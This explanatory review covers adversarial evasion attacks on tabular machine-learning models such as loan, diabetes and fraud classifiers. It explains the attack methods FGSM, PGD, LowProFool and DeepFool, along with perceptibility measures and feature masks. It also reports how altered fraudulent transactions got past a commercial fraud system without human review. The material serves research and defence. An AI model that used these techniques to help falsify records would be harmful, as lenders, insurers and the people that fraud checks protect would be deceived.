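# Imperceptible adversarial changes to real-world records: immutable features, validity rules and the cost of altering data

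## How small changes to a record can mislead a model

Banks, hospitals and online marketplaces use machine-learning models to assess records such as loan applications, hospital stays and lodging listings. A record is one row of a table, and each named column, such as income or blood pressure, is a feature, or field. The model computes a label from the row, such as "will repay" or "will default". An adversarial example is a record that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get the label wrong. An evasion attack is an attempt to produce such a record against a model already in use, changing only the model's input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training.

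Most of the theory was developed for images, and there is less work on tables. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* and traced the first warning about tabular data to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* by Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019). Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors, which also work from lists of features, are older. Ballet and colleagues imagined a bank customer who puts false information on a loan application that the model would otherwise reject. The application still has to look credible to an expert who might read it.

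### An invented loan record

Take an application from a person who does not exist:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 34 |
| Annual income | $48,000 |
| Loan amount | $10,000 |
| Term | 36 months |
| Interest rate | 12% a year |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 |
| Open credit accounts | 6 |
| Total credit accounts | 14 |
| Housing | Renting |

Real lending data look much like this invented record but have more features. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, with 28 features each. Some of the values in the invented record depend on each other. At 1% interest a month, 36 payments of $332.14 clear a debt of $10,000, so changing the instalment alone would make the record inconsistent.

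Suppose that this applicant will in fact default and that the model predicts as much. Write x for the record as a list of numbers, y for its true label and f for the model. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. Some attacks have no budget and search for the smallest δ that changes the model's label; He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, call these unbounded. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, pointed out that a defender can undo an attack that merely changes the label by slightly shifting the decision threshold. They therefore modelled an attacker who wants the model to be confidently wrong.

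The size of a change depends on the norm, the formula that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose the age in the loan record goes from 34 to 38 and the number of open accounts goes from 6 to 3. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed fields, so it is 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the amounts, so it is 4 + 3 = 7. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(4² + 3²) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4.

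Adding a change of four years to a change of three accounts gives 7, but the total has no meaningful unit. If income also rises by $500, the ℓ2 norm jumps from 5 to about 500.02, and the other two changes barely affect it. The usual remedy is to rescale every field, often to run from 0 to 1, but then the chosen ranges determine which changes count as equal. If income runs from $0 to $200,000 and age from 18 to 78, a step of 0.1 means $20,000 in one field and six years in the other. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* that an attacker on tables would rather keep ℓ0, the number of changed fields, low, because the differing scales compromise the other three norms.

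### How an attack finds the change

How an attacker finds a change that misleads a model depends largely on what they know about it. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. This is a strong assumption, since few loan applicants would have anything near that access to a lender's model, and researchers make it mainly to test a model against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit records and see the outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained parameters.

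White-box attacks usually follow the gradient. This is a list with one number per input, giving the direction and rate at which the model's error would change if that input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where J is the model's error and ∇ₓJ its gradient. Only the sign of each entry matters, so every input with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever makes the error grow.

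Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the budget, PGD projects the input back, moving it to a nearby point inside the budget. It often starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on images from many random starts and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only the gradient would not do much better, and PGD has been a standard test since.

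Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can matter in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and all n inputs move by ε in the harmful direction, the score shifts by ε·m·n. With m = 1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 1,500 for an image with 150,000 pixel values, but only 0.09 for the loan record with its nine fields.

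A record should therefore need bigger changes per field than a photograph does per pixel, and published settings fit that expectation. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) compared values of ε for FGSM and PGD on tables and chose 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 in their best-known image example, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. They went up to 0.25 on handwritten digits, but there each pixel is roughly either ink or blank.

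With the larger budget, the attacks also work on tables. In the 2024 experiments, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) correctly labelled 85.26% of the test records in Adult, a dataset of people labelled by income. After the FGSM attack, it mislabelled 84.95% of them. The two figures are so close that the attack probably reversed almost every prediction, including those that were originally wrong.

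An attacker without white-box access can train a surrogate model to imitate the target and attack that instead. In the procedure Biggio and colleagues described, the attacker collects similar data, labels them with the target's outputs where those are available, trains the surrogate and follows its gradient. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples that mislead one model to mislead others. Surrogates are also useful for attacking tabular models, many of which consist of decision trees and so have no useful gradient to follow. He and colleagues left tree models out of their 2024 experiments for that reason.

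### Why the image standard fails for records

For images, "imperceptible" has a fairly natural meaning. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to bright. Mądry and colleagues chose a set of permitted changes meant to capture how similar two images look. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but warned that no distance matches human perception perfectly. Still, people look at a photograph as a whole and have no reason to inspect individual pixels.

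A person reading a loan application sees age and income as separate, meaningful values, so a change that is small by an algorithm's distance measure can look absurd on the page. In a 2024 study by He and colleagues, an unbounded gradient attack called DeepFool altered a record from COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend. It changed a man of 80 with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38 of them, but left the age-group field at "Greater than 45". In the same study, another attack raised the body-mass index of a patient in a diabetes dataset from 30.2 to 67.1.

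Ballet and colleagues expected a loan expert to examine income far more closely than minor details, which is why measures of perceptibility often weight fields differently. Missing values cause a different problem, because no change from a blank to a number counts as small. *TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, gives the example of bank customers whose entry for previous loans is missing.

The definition of an attack is also harder to apply to records, because a small change can alter the true label. The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y assumes that the true label y stays the same, which is safe when someone brightens a photograph of a cat by 1/255. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an employment field that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The change has an ℓ0 norm of 1, the smallest possible, yet a lender might now be right to refuse the loan. An applicant who invents a job is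 as likely to default as before, but one who really finds a job may have become a better risk, in which case a model that changes its answer has made no mistake.

Models take numbers as input, so categories have to be converted to numbers. Numbering the housing options 1 for renting, 2 for owning and 3 for a mortgage would impose an order that does not exist. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each option its own column, with a one in the column that applies and zeros in the others, so renting becomes [1, 0, 0].

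If the gradient favours owning over the other two categories, an FGSM step with ε = 0.3 produces [0.7, 0.3, −0.3], which would mean seven tenths tenant, three tenths owner and minus three tenths mortgage holder. No valid record can contain these values. Mathov and colleagues call the gradient for an unordered category arbitrary at best. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained black-box attack called HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into the columns for a "State" field, where a valid record has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else.

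Rounding [0.7, 0.3, −0.3] to a valid category does not help the attack, because the first entry is still the largest and the field returns to renting. An actual switch from [1, 0, 0] to [0, 1, 0] has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √2, about 1.41, however similar the two categories are in practice. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, describe the resulting dilemma: a tight budget rules out nearly all changes of category, while one loose enough to permit them also allows large changes to the numeric fields. In the 2024 experiments, FGSM and PGD left the race and sex fields unchanged. The encoding is the better explanation for this, since the attacks have no safeguards.

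### Three barriers to a change

An image file stays valid as long as each pixel value is clipped to its permitted range. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts this with tables, which mix whole numbers, continuous values and categories, each with its own limits. A change to a record can fail because the result breaks a rule, but also because the attacker cannot make the change or because a checker notices it. The loan record shows that any one of these can happen without the other two.

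An attack might lower the number of open accounts in a loan applicant's record from 6 to 5. The altered record breaks no rule and looks ordinary. But if the lender gets that number from a credit bureau rather than the application form, the applicant cannot change it. Experiments represent this restriction with a feature mask, which freezes the field during the attack.

Another change would cut the loan to $9,500 but leave the instalment at $332.14. Anyone may ask for a smaller loan, and few readers would calculate that the instalment should now be $315.54. The record is still inconsistent, and software that checks the repayment formula, a relation rule between four fields, would reject it.

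An income of $480,000 fails for a different reason. The applicant can type the extra zero, and no formula rules out a high earner who rents a home or borrows $10,000, but a loan officer would very probably question the figure.

Researchers group these requirements differently. A 2024 study by He and colleagues counts frozen fields, realistic ranges and links between fields, along with distance, as parts of imperceptibility. Dyrmishi and colleagues put frozen fields and rules under "feasibility" and treat how a record looks to an expert separately, as "plausibility". *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, does not count a record that breaks the rules as a realistic adversarial example, however close it is to the original. The same attack can therefore have quite different success rates depending on which constraints the experimenters enforced. *Adversarial Training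 for Tabular Credit Scoring* warns that attacks without constraints easily produce applicants who could not exist.

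## When a change to a record would be noticed

A formula can catch a wrong instalment, but it usually takes a person to question an income of $480,000. To study the risk that a person will notice a change, researchers need a measure that is low when a checker would overlook the change and high when the checker would query it. Ballet and colleagues proposed one in 2019, and some later measures build on theirs.

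### Weighting fields by importance

Because Ballet and colleagues expected a loan expert to study income more closely than minor details, they gave each field a weight. If r is the list of changes to a record and v is the list of weights, the perceptibility of the change is

d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖,

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry before taking the norm.

The invented loan applicant earns $48,000 and has had 14 credit accounts in total. Suppose income ranges from $0 to $200,000 and total accounts from 0 to 50, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that income has a weight of 0.9 and total accounts a weight of 0.1.

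| Change | Rescaled change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from $48,000 to $58,000 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Total accounts from 14 to 29 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 |

The change to the accounts is six times as large as the change to income, but its score is a third lower. If an attack made both changes, the ℓ2 version of d(r) would be √(0.045² + 0.030²), or about 0.054.

Ballet and colleagues built a white-box attack around this measure and called it LowProFool. It searches for the changes r that give the lowest value of

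L(x + r, t) + λ‖r ⊙ v‖.

Here t is the label the attacker wants, such as "will repay", and L is the model's error when t is treated as the correct label. The number λ sets how heavily the search weighs perceptibility.

The search begins with the unaltered record, so r is a list of zeros. In each round, the algorithm computes the gradient of the whole expression. The first term pushes the record towards the label t, while the second pulls every change back towards zero, most strongly in the fields with large weights. The algorithm takes a small step that lowers the sum, adds it to r and clips any value that has left its permitted range. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, even if the model's label changes earlier, and then returns the version with the lowest d(r) among those that changed the label.

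Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on four credit datasets and reported a high success rate. Because the weights penalize changes to minor fields only lightly, a change with a low d(r) can still be large when measured without the weights. No loan expert took part in the experiments.

The weights are the method's weak point. Ballet and colleagues had no record of which fields experts look at, so they weighted each field by its absolute correlation with the label. Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. A doctor may worry about both very low and very high blood pressure, for example, yet the correlation for that field can be near zero. Correlation also makes little sense for unordered categories, and they dropped those fields. In a loan application, that could mean leaving out the purpose of the loan and the applicant's housing, which a loan officer would surely read.

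A low d(r) also does not show whether the altered record obeys the rules of its dataset. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran LowProFool against five neural networks on data about phishing links, credit and botnet traffic. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered record misled the network and broke no rules. Accuracy fell in only one of the 15 pairings of network and dataset, from 69.5% to 69.2%.

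### Separating what staff check from what the model uses

In Ballet and colleagues' measure, one list of weights has to represent the expert's attention, although it comes from the statistics of the outcome. An attacker would rather keep the two apart, because the ideal field to alter is one that staff ignore and the model relies on. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, built a norm on that idea at Sony, with fraud detection in mind:

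n = ‖p(αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv])‖.

For each field, p is the change, h is 1 if staff check the field and 0 if they do not, and v is its importance to the model. The constants α and β set the balance between checking and importance. A change to a checked field is multiplied by α + βv, and a change to an unchecked one by β(1 − v). With α and β both at 0.5, the multipliers work out as follows:

| Field | Importance v | Multiplier |
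|---|---|---|
| Checked, important to the model | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Checked, unimportant | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Unchecked, unimportant | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Unchecked, important | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Cartella and colleagues give an unchecked, unimportant field a multiplier as high as 0.45, even though nobody would see a change to it, because changing it does little to the model's output. Their norm therefore partly measures wasted effort, and a high value does not always mean that someone would notice the change.

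They tested it on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. Their model, an ensemble of decision trees, correctly flagged 82 risky applications in the test data, and they attacked those. They assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields, including the purpose and amount of the loan. They ran three black-box attacks, first with an ordinary norm and then with their own, and counted how many of those 10 fields were altered.

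| Attack | Checked fields altered, ordinary norm | Checked fields altered, custom norm | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 64% |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 16% |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 16% |

All three attacks misled the model on every application under both norms. The custom norm reduced the average number of checked fields the Boundary attack altered from about 7.2 to 2.6 per application. But ZOO altered only about 1.9 with its original norm, so the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm on this dataset.

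In one case, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127, below the rejection threshold of 0.192. Cartella and colleagues thought it evident that such a change is highly imperceptible. That depends on who reads the application, since a bank that holds the account can look up its status.

They also sent 44 altered fraudulent transactions to an unnamed commercial fraud-detection system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%), so no human investigator saw those six. When a model decides which transactions people review, misleading it into accepting a transaction also prevents human review, even if a reviewer would have noticed something wrong.

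### Seven properties of an imperceptible change

Weighting each field separately cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In 2024, He and colleagues drew on earlier work to list seven properties that an imperceptible change should have. Four of them have formulas, in which x is the original record and x′ is the altered one.

| Property | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | A small total change | ‖x′ − x‖, using ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
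| Sparsity | Few altered fields | ‖x′ − x‖₀ |
| Deviation | A change in line with how the fields vary together | √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ) |
| Sensitivity | Little change to numeric fields with a narrow spread | Σ \|x′ᵢ − xᵢ\| / SDᵢ |
| Immutability | No change to fields such as race | None |
| Feasibility | Values within a realistic range | None |
| Interdependency | Linked fields that still agree | None |

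Sensitivity divides each change by the field's standard deviation, SDᵢ, a measure of how widely its values spread. If the standard deviation is $40,000 for incomes and 4 percentage points for interest rates, raising the income by $4,000 adds 0.1 to the score, and cutting the rate by 4 points adds 1. Measuring changes against a field's usual variation avoids the arbitrary ranges that come with rescaling each field from 0 to 1.

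The formula for deviation is the Mahalanobis distance. V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each field varies and how closely each pair of fields moves together. Suppose income and loan amount, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8, so people with higher incomes tend to borrow more. If both values rise by 1, the ordinary ℓ2 distance is √2 and the Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05. If income rises by 1 and the loan falls by 1, the ℓ2 distance is still √2, but the Mahalanobis distance is 3.16, three times as large, because the change goes against the usual pattern.

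He and colleagues (2025) singled out deviation as critical, arguing that a change that disturbs the statistical patterns of the data can be detected as an anomaly. But the formula measures only how far a record has moved from its original, so an unusual applicant whose record is altered slightly gets a low score even though the record is still unusual. Judging whether the altered record is likely in its own right requires a probability model, which is the basis of consistency.

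The last three properties depend on knowledge of the subject, so the 2024 team assessed them by examining altered records. The team uses "feasibility" to mean only that a value falls within a realistic range, such as an age below 200.

### Five attacks on five datasets

He and colleagues then tested FGSM, PGD, LowProFool, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool looks for the shortest route across the model's decision boundary, while the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change together with a term for misleading the model. They used three kinds of model and five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Diabetes and Breast Cancer. LowProFool ran only on Diabetes and Breast Cancer, where every field is numeric. The results for logistic regression on Diabetes, which has eight fields, are typical in some ways:

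| Attack | Success rate | Fields altered | Proximity (ℓ2) | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
| LowProFool | 75.8% | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 75.0% | 8.0 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

All of the attacks altered nearly every numeric field. On Breast Cancer, they changed an average of between 29.8 and 30 of the 30 fields, excluding one attack-model pairing that rarely succeeded. On the three datasets with categorical fields, they mostly changed the four or five numeric fields and left the categorical ones alone. These methods spread changes across a record much as an image attack can spread tiny changes over thousands of pixels. A clerk comparing such a record with an earlier copy would find discrepancies in almost every numeric field.

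LowProFool came out worst of the three attacks without a budget, although it was the only one designed for tables. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because none of the four formulas includes the importance weights that LowProFool tries to respect. It was also not worst everywhere: against logistic regression on Breast Cancer, DeepFool's changes were larger, with an ℓ2 distance of 1.70 against 1.30. But the individual records are harder to excuse. One belonged to a 24-year-old whom the model had classed as free of diabetes:

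| Field | Original | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 86 | 136.0 | 159.5 | 199.0 |
| Body-mass index | 30.2 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 67.1 |
| Insulin | 71 | 69.3 | 51.3 | 30.8 |
| Age | 24 | 24.3 | 32.7 | 41.7 |

Glucose and body-mass index had the largest weights in this logistic regression, and a doctor assessing someone for diabetes would certainly look at glucose. The weights should have kept LowProFool from changing such fields much, but it changed them more than the other two attacks did. In a second record it again finished with glucose at exactly 199 and body-mass index at exactly 67.1, so it probably stopped only because it had reached the maximum permitted values. The team had set λ to 0.5, and a higher value might have limited these changes.

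DeepFool performed better on the formulas but altered fields that the team considered immutable. When it attacked the neural network trained on Adult, it changed race in 648 of 6,513 records (9.95%), sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. Against logistic regression on the same data, it changed race in only 17 records, and against a linear support vector classifier in none. Checking only one model can therefore miss changes to immutable fields.

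In the COMPAS record where DeepFool lowered a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group unchanged, it also changed his race from Caucasian to Native American and his length of stay from 0 to 799. The record of another man, aged 83, ended with the same age, number of prior offences and length of stay as the first, but his age group changed from "Greater than 45" to "Less than 25", which matched his new age. This match was a coincidence, according to He et al., because DeepFool has no mechanism for keeping fields consistent. A rule linking age to age group would have caught the first altered record but not the second.

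The team concluded that attacks that succeed more often tend to make more noticeable changes. The clearest example is the neural network on the Adult dataset, where the Carlini–Wagner attack kept its average ℓ2 distance to 0.19 but succeeded on only 45% of the records, while DeepFool succeeded on 85% with a distance of 0.96. This is good evidence that a method that makes only tiny changes will often fail.

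Their other argument is less convincing. They compared successful and failed examples from the same attack and found that the successful ones generally involved larger changes. But they counted an attack as successful whenever the model's final answer was wrong, and DeepFool's success rates nearly match the models' original accuracy. On COMPAS, for instance, logistic regression was right 79.6% of the time and DeepFool succeeded 79.3% of the time. Many of the failures may therefore be records that the model originally misclassified and the attack happened to correct. Such records tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to flip the answer, and that alone could make the failures look subtler.

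### Combining the measures into one score

*TabAttackBench*, a 2025 follow-up by He and colleagues, covers eleven datasets and four models, including two built on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It drops LowProFool and adds BIM, which repeats the FGSM step several times. It also adds random noise as a baseline, to show the effect of similar but undirected changes.

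To measure deviation, they now reported an outlier rate, the share of altered records whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a statistical cut-off. On Adult, the rate was at or near 100% for FGSM, BIM and PGD, 20% to 46% for DeepFool, depending on the model, and 14% to 34% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The cut-off is designed for distances from the average record, but the printed formula still measures the distance from the original record. If the code follows the formula, the rate shows how many records moved far from their originals, rather than how many became unusual compared with the average record.

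PGD appeared to alter about half of the category columns, while most of the other attacks left them unchanged when the target was a neural network. He et al. suggested that PGD's projection step helps it move between categories. A simpler explanation may be that PGD starts by nudging every column at random. Most one-hot columns contain a 0, so if the software clips values below 0, about half of the nudges to those columns disappear and the other half remain as small fractions. A column that goes from 0 to 0.1 counts as altered, although the applicant's category has not changed and no real record could contain that value.

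To compare the attacks, the team combined proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity into an "Imperceptibility Score". Despite its name, a high score means an obvious change. They compressed each measure with the function ln(x + 1) and took the harmonic mean, weighting all four equally. They then used the best results from random noise, a success rate of 65.9% and a score of 0.181, as thresholds to divide the attacks into groups.

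DeepFool best balanced success and imperceptibility, with most of its results both more successful and less perceptible than the noise. FGSM, BIM and PGD were successful but easy to notice. The Carlini–Wagner results formed two clusters that were both hard to notice, but only one was successful.

The harmonic mean is a questionable choice here because one excellent score can hide three poor ones. He and colleagues picked it because it responds strongly to low values, which they expected to expose a weakness in any single measure, but on this scale low values are good. An attack that scores 0.01 on sensitivity and 0.9 on each of the other three measures has a harmonic mean of about 0.04, far below the cut-off of 0.181. DeepFool also beat FGSM on distance and outlier rate taken separately, so the ranking of those two is probably right, but the cut-off between perceptible and imperceptible is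 much less reliable.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) evaluates the model's behaviour as well as the altered record. It compares seven black-box attacks on four tree-based models, using data on intensive-care patients, hateful Twitter users and video transmission. One test checks the altered record for anomalous values, and the other checks which features were important to the model's decision. An altered record might look normal to a clerk but still lead the model to rely on an unusual set of fields, which monitoring software could detect.

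The newest measure, from November 2026, belongs to AURORA, a testing tool that *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduced. AURORA adds a straight-line distance for numeric fields to a count of changed category columns. Switching one category changes two one-hot columns, so it adds 2. A record counts in full towards the attack's success as long as its total distance is no more than

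2C + Σ |median(Xⱼ)|,

where C is the number of categorical fields and the sum runs over the medians of the numeric ones. Beyond that threshold, the record's weight falls steadily, reaching 0.1 at twice the threshold.

A gradual discount is sensible, since no sharp line separates a plausible change from an implausible one. But the threshold is very generous, because the 2C term is large enough for every category to change at once. In Adult, an attack could replace all eight categorical fields, including race, sex and marital status, and the record would still count in full.

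### The missing comparison with human judgement

All of these measures are meant to predict what a checker would notice, but their designers set the weights and thresholds by assumption or from the data. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues pointed out that nobody had compared the proposed measures with human assessments, or even with each other. They considered this important because staff who check records by hand could stop an attack that misleads the model. In their own experiments they used the ℓ2 norm because it was the most established choice.

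Little research has examined whether people would notice a change to a record. Of the 53 studies in the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 23 focused on whether adversarial examples are feasible, and only one, the 2019 paper by Ballet and colleagues, focused on whether they look plausible. No later study appears to have shown altered records to loan officers, clinicians or fraud investigators and recorded what they noticed.

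There is good reason to doubt that the existing measures would do well in such a study. Most of them compare the altered record with the original, which a loan officer reading a new application has never seen. Total accounts going from 14 to 29 is a big change, but an application that lists 29 accounts may look ordinary. The measures can also disagree. An attack that changes one minor field by a large amount counts as small under Ballet and colleagues' weighted distance and under sparsity, but as large under ℓ∞. Without evidence from reviewers, we can't tell which measure best matches what a person would notice.

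A useful experiment would mix altered applications with genuine ones and ask experienced staff which they would query. The genuine ones provide a baseline, since real records are often strange. If underwriters query 10% of genuine applications and 12% of altered ones, the alterations are close to imperceptible, whatever their Mahalanobis distance. The results would also show which fields staff read. Ballet and colleagues had to infer this from correlations, and Cartella and colleagues had to guess.

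Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) call imperceptibility ill-defined for tabular data and say that it can be irrelevant. They prefer to ask what a change would cost the attacker. The six fraudulent transactions that Cartella and colleagues got past a working system support this argument, because the system accepted them before anyone could look at them.

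## Immutable features and the masks that freeze them

An attacker may be unable to change a value, such as an account number that a lender gets from a credit bureau, even when nobody would notice the change.

Researchers represent such limits with a set of immutable features. Number the fields of a record from 1 to d, and let I be the set of numbers belonging to the immutable ones. If x is the original record and x* the altered one, Mathov and colleagues require that

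x*ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in I.

If age is in the set of immutable features, every altered version of the invented loan record must still give the applicant's age as 34. Changing it to 35 breaks the condition as much as changing it to 70. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 33 limited which fields may change.

### How a mask works

An attack can enforce the condition with a feature mask, m, which has a 1 for each field the attack may change and a 0 for each field it may not. Suppose the attack has computed a list of changes, Δ, for its next step. In *FraudBench*, it first replaces that list with

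Δ ← m ⊙ Δ.

Multiplying a change by 0 removes it, and multiplying it by 1 keeps it as it is. The attack then adds the remaining changes to the record, projects the result back into the budget and fixes certain rule violations before the next step.

For the loan record, suppose that the lender takes the age from an identity document, gets the account numbers from a credit bureau and sets the interest rate and instalment itself. The applicant supplies the other four fields. One step might then look like this:

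| Field | Proposed change | Mask | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +3 years | 0 | None |
| Annual income | +$4,000 | 1 | +$4,000 |
| Loan amount | −$2,000 | 1 | −$2,000 |
| Term | None | 1 | None |
| Interest rate | −1 point | 0 | None |
| Monthly instalment | −$20 | 0 | None |
| Open credit accounts | −1 | 0 | None |
| Total credit accounts | +2 | 0 | None |
| Housing | None | 1 | None |

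The result satisfies the mask but breaks the repayment formula, since a loan of $8,000 costs $265.71 a month and the frozen instalment field still shows $332.14. The applicant cannot set the instalment directly, but it is not immutable, because it changes whenever they ask for a different sum. The *FraudBench* attack avoids this error by recalculating the instalment after each step.

One-hot encoding gives the model more columns than the record has fields, so the mask has to grow too. *FraudBench* starts with a mask for the original fields and copies each entry to every column that comes from that field. Housing has three columns, so the nine entries for the loan record become eleven:

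0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 → 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1.

The mask needs the same entry for every column of a field. If it froze only the "renting" column, the attack could put a 1 under "owning" while the 1 under "renting" remained, and the record would show the applicant as both a tenant and an owner.

Sometimes a mask has a zero for a feature that a real applicant could change, because the attack algorithm can't change it without producing invalid values. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, the applicant can in principle change the purpose of the loan and their zip code. But the mask for the gradient attacks also had to prevent fractional categories, so those attacks apparently changed only numeric fields. The two categorical fields could change only in a separate test with random noise, which swapped one whole category for another.

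Freezing a field can also leave the other fields inconsistent with it. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) addresses this problem for counterfactual explanations, which show how a record would have to differ for the model to give another answer. The method adds noise to a record, then removes it in stages while steering the record towards the desired label. If it restored a frozen location only at the end, the record might combine one city with a rent typical of another. It therefore inserts a suitably noisy version of the location at each stage, so that the other fields can adjust to it, and restores the exact value at the last step.

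### Why researchers freeze a field

Papers freeze fields for different reasons but often don't distinguish between those reasons. Dyrmishi and colleagues put "immutable or user-inaccessible features" in a single category, with age and blood type as examples. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) freezes "immutable or highly audited fields", although auditing a field doesn't prevent changes and only makes them more likely to be caught. These distinctions matter because the same reason may not restrain every attacker.

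A patient's blood type cannot change, but someone with access to the database can change the record of it. Mathov and colleagues recognise this but exclude such changes because nobody could make them in real life. That makes sense for an attacker who has to change the facts in order to change the record, but much less sense for the bank customer in Ballet and colleagues' example, who lies on the form. The permanence of a fact helps against a liar only if somebody compares the entry with the truth, for instance by testing the patient's blood again.

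Credit-bureau data are different because the facts behind them can change easily. An applicant can close a credit account but cannot edit the bureau's count of open accounts. *FraudBench* freezes such fields on the grounds that borrowers influence only what they report themselves. This reasoning depends on the attacker, since a dishonest bureau employee might be able to edit the fields a borrower cannot. The two attackers therefore need different masks.

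Mathov and colleagues also freeze fields that are "at least very difficult" to change, and give a person's address as an example. People can move, so freezing the address assumes that nobody would do so just to influence a model. That assumption is reasonable for a $10,000 loan but less so for a very large one.

Race and sex are often in the immutable set for ethical reasons. He et al. argue that changing someone's gender, age or ethnic group to influence a loan approval would exhibit bias, so an attack should not do it. This is a good rule for recourse tools, which tell rejected applicants what they could do to be accepted. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering the inputs they can act on. It excludes marital status, for example, since a lender should not advise anyone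 to marry or divorce. An auditor studying what applicants can fairly be expected to change would freeze the same fields.

An attacker has no reason to follow a rule that immutable features must stay fixed. If a form has a field for ethnic group and nobody checks the answer, that field is among the easiest to falsify. A security test that freezes it leaves out an attack that might work.

Freezing immutable features can also hide a fault in the model. When He and colleagues ran DeepFool without a mask against a logistic regression trained on COMPAS, it changed race in 8 of 1,408 records and sex in none. The model gave race considerable weight and sex very little, so the attack exposed a dependence on race that a masked attack would have missed. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) similarly notes that telling older bank clients to "grow younger" is useless as advice,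 but that a model that produces such advice is biased by age. An audit is therefore worth running with these fields free to change as well as frozen.

### Fields that change in only one direction

A person's real age can rise but not fall. A simple mask cannot express this, because it either freezes age or allows an attack to turn a 34-year-old into a 24-year-old.

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with action sets. For a field j with current value xⱼ, the action set Aⱼ(xⱼ) lists every change the person may make. If the only entry is 0, that person cannot change the field. For example, a field might be 1 for people with a doctorate and 0 for everyone else. Someone without a doctorate has the action set {0, 1}, because they can stay as they are or earn one. Someone with a doctorate has the set {0}. Ustun and colleagues call such a field conditionally immutable.

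They then look for the easiest change that leads to a favourable decision:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

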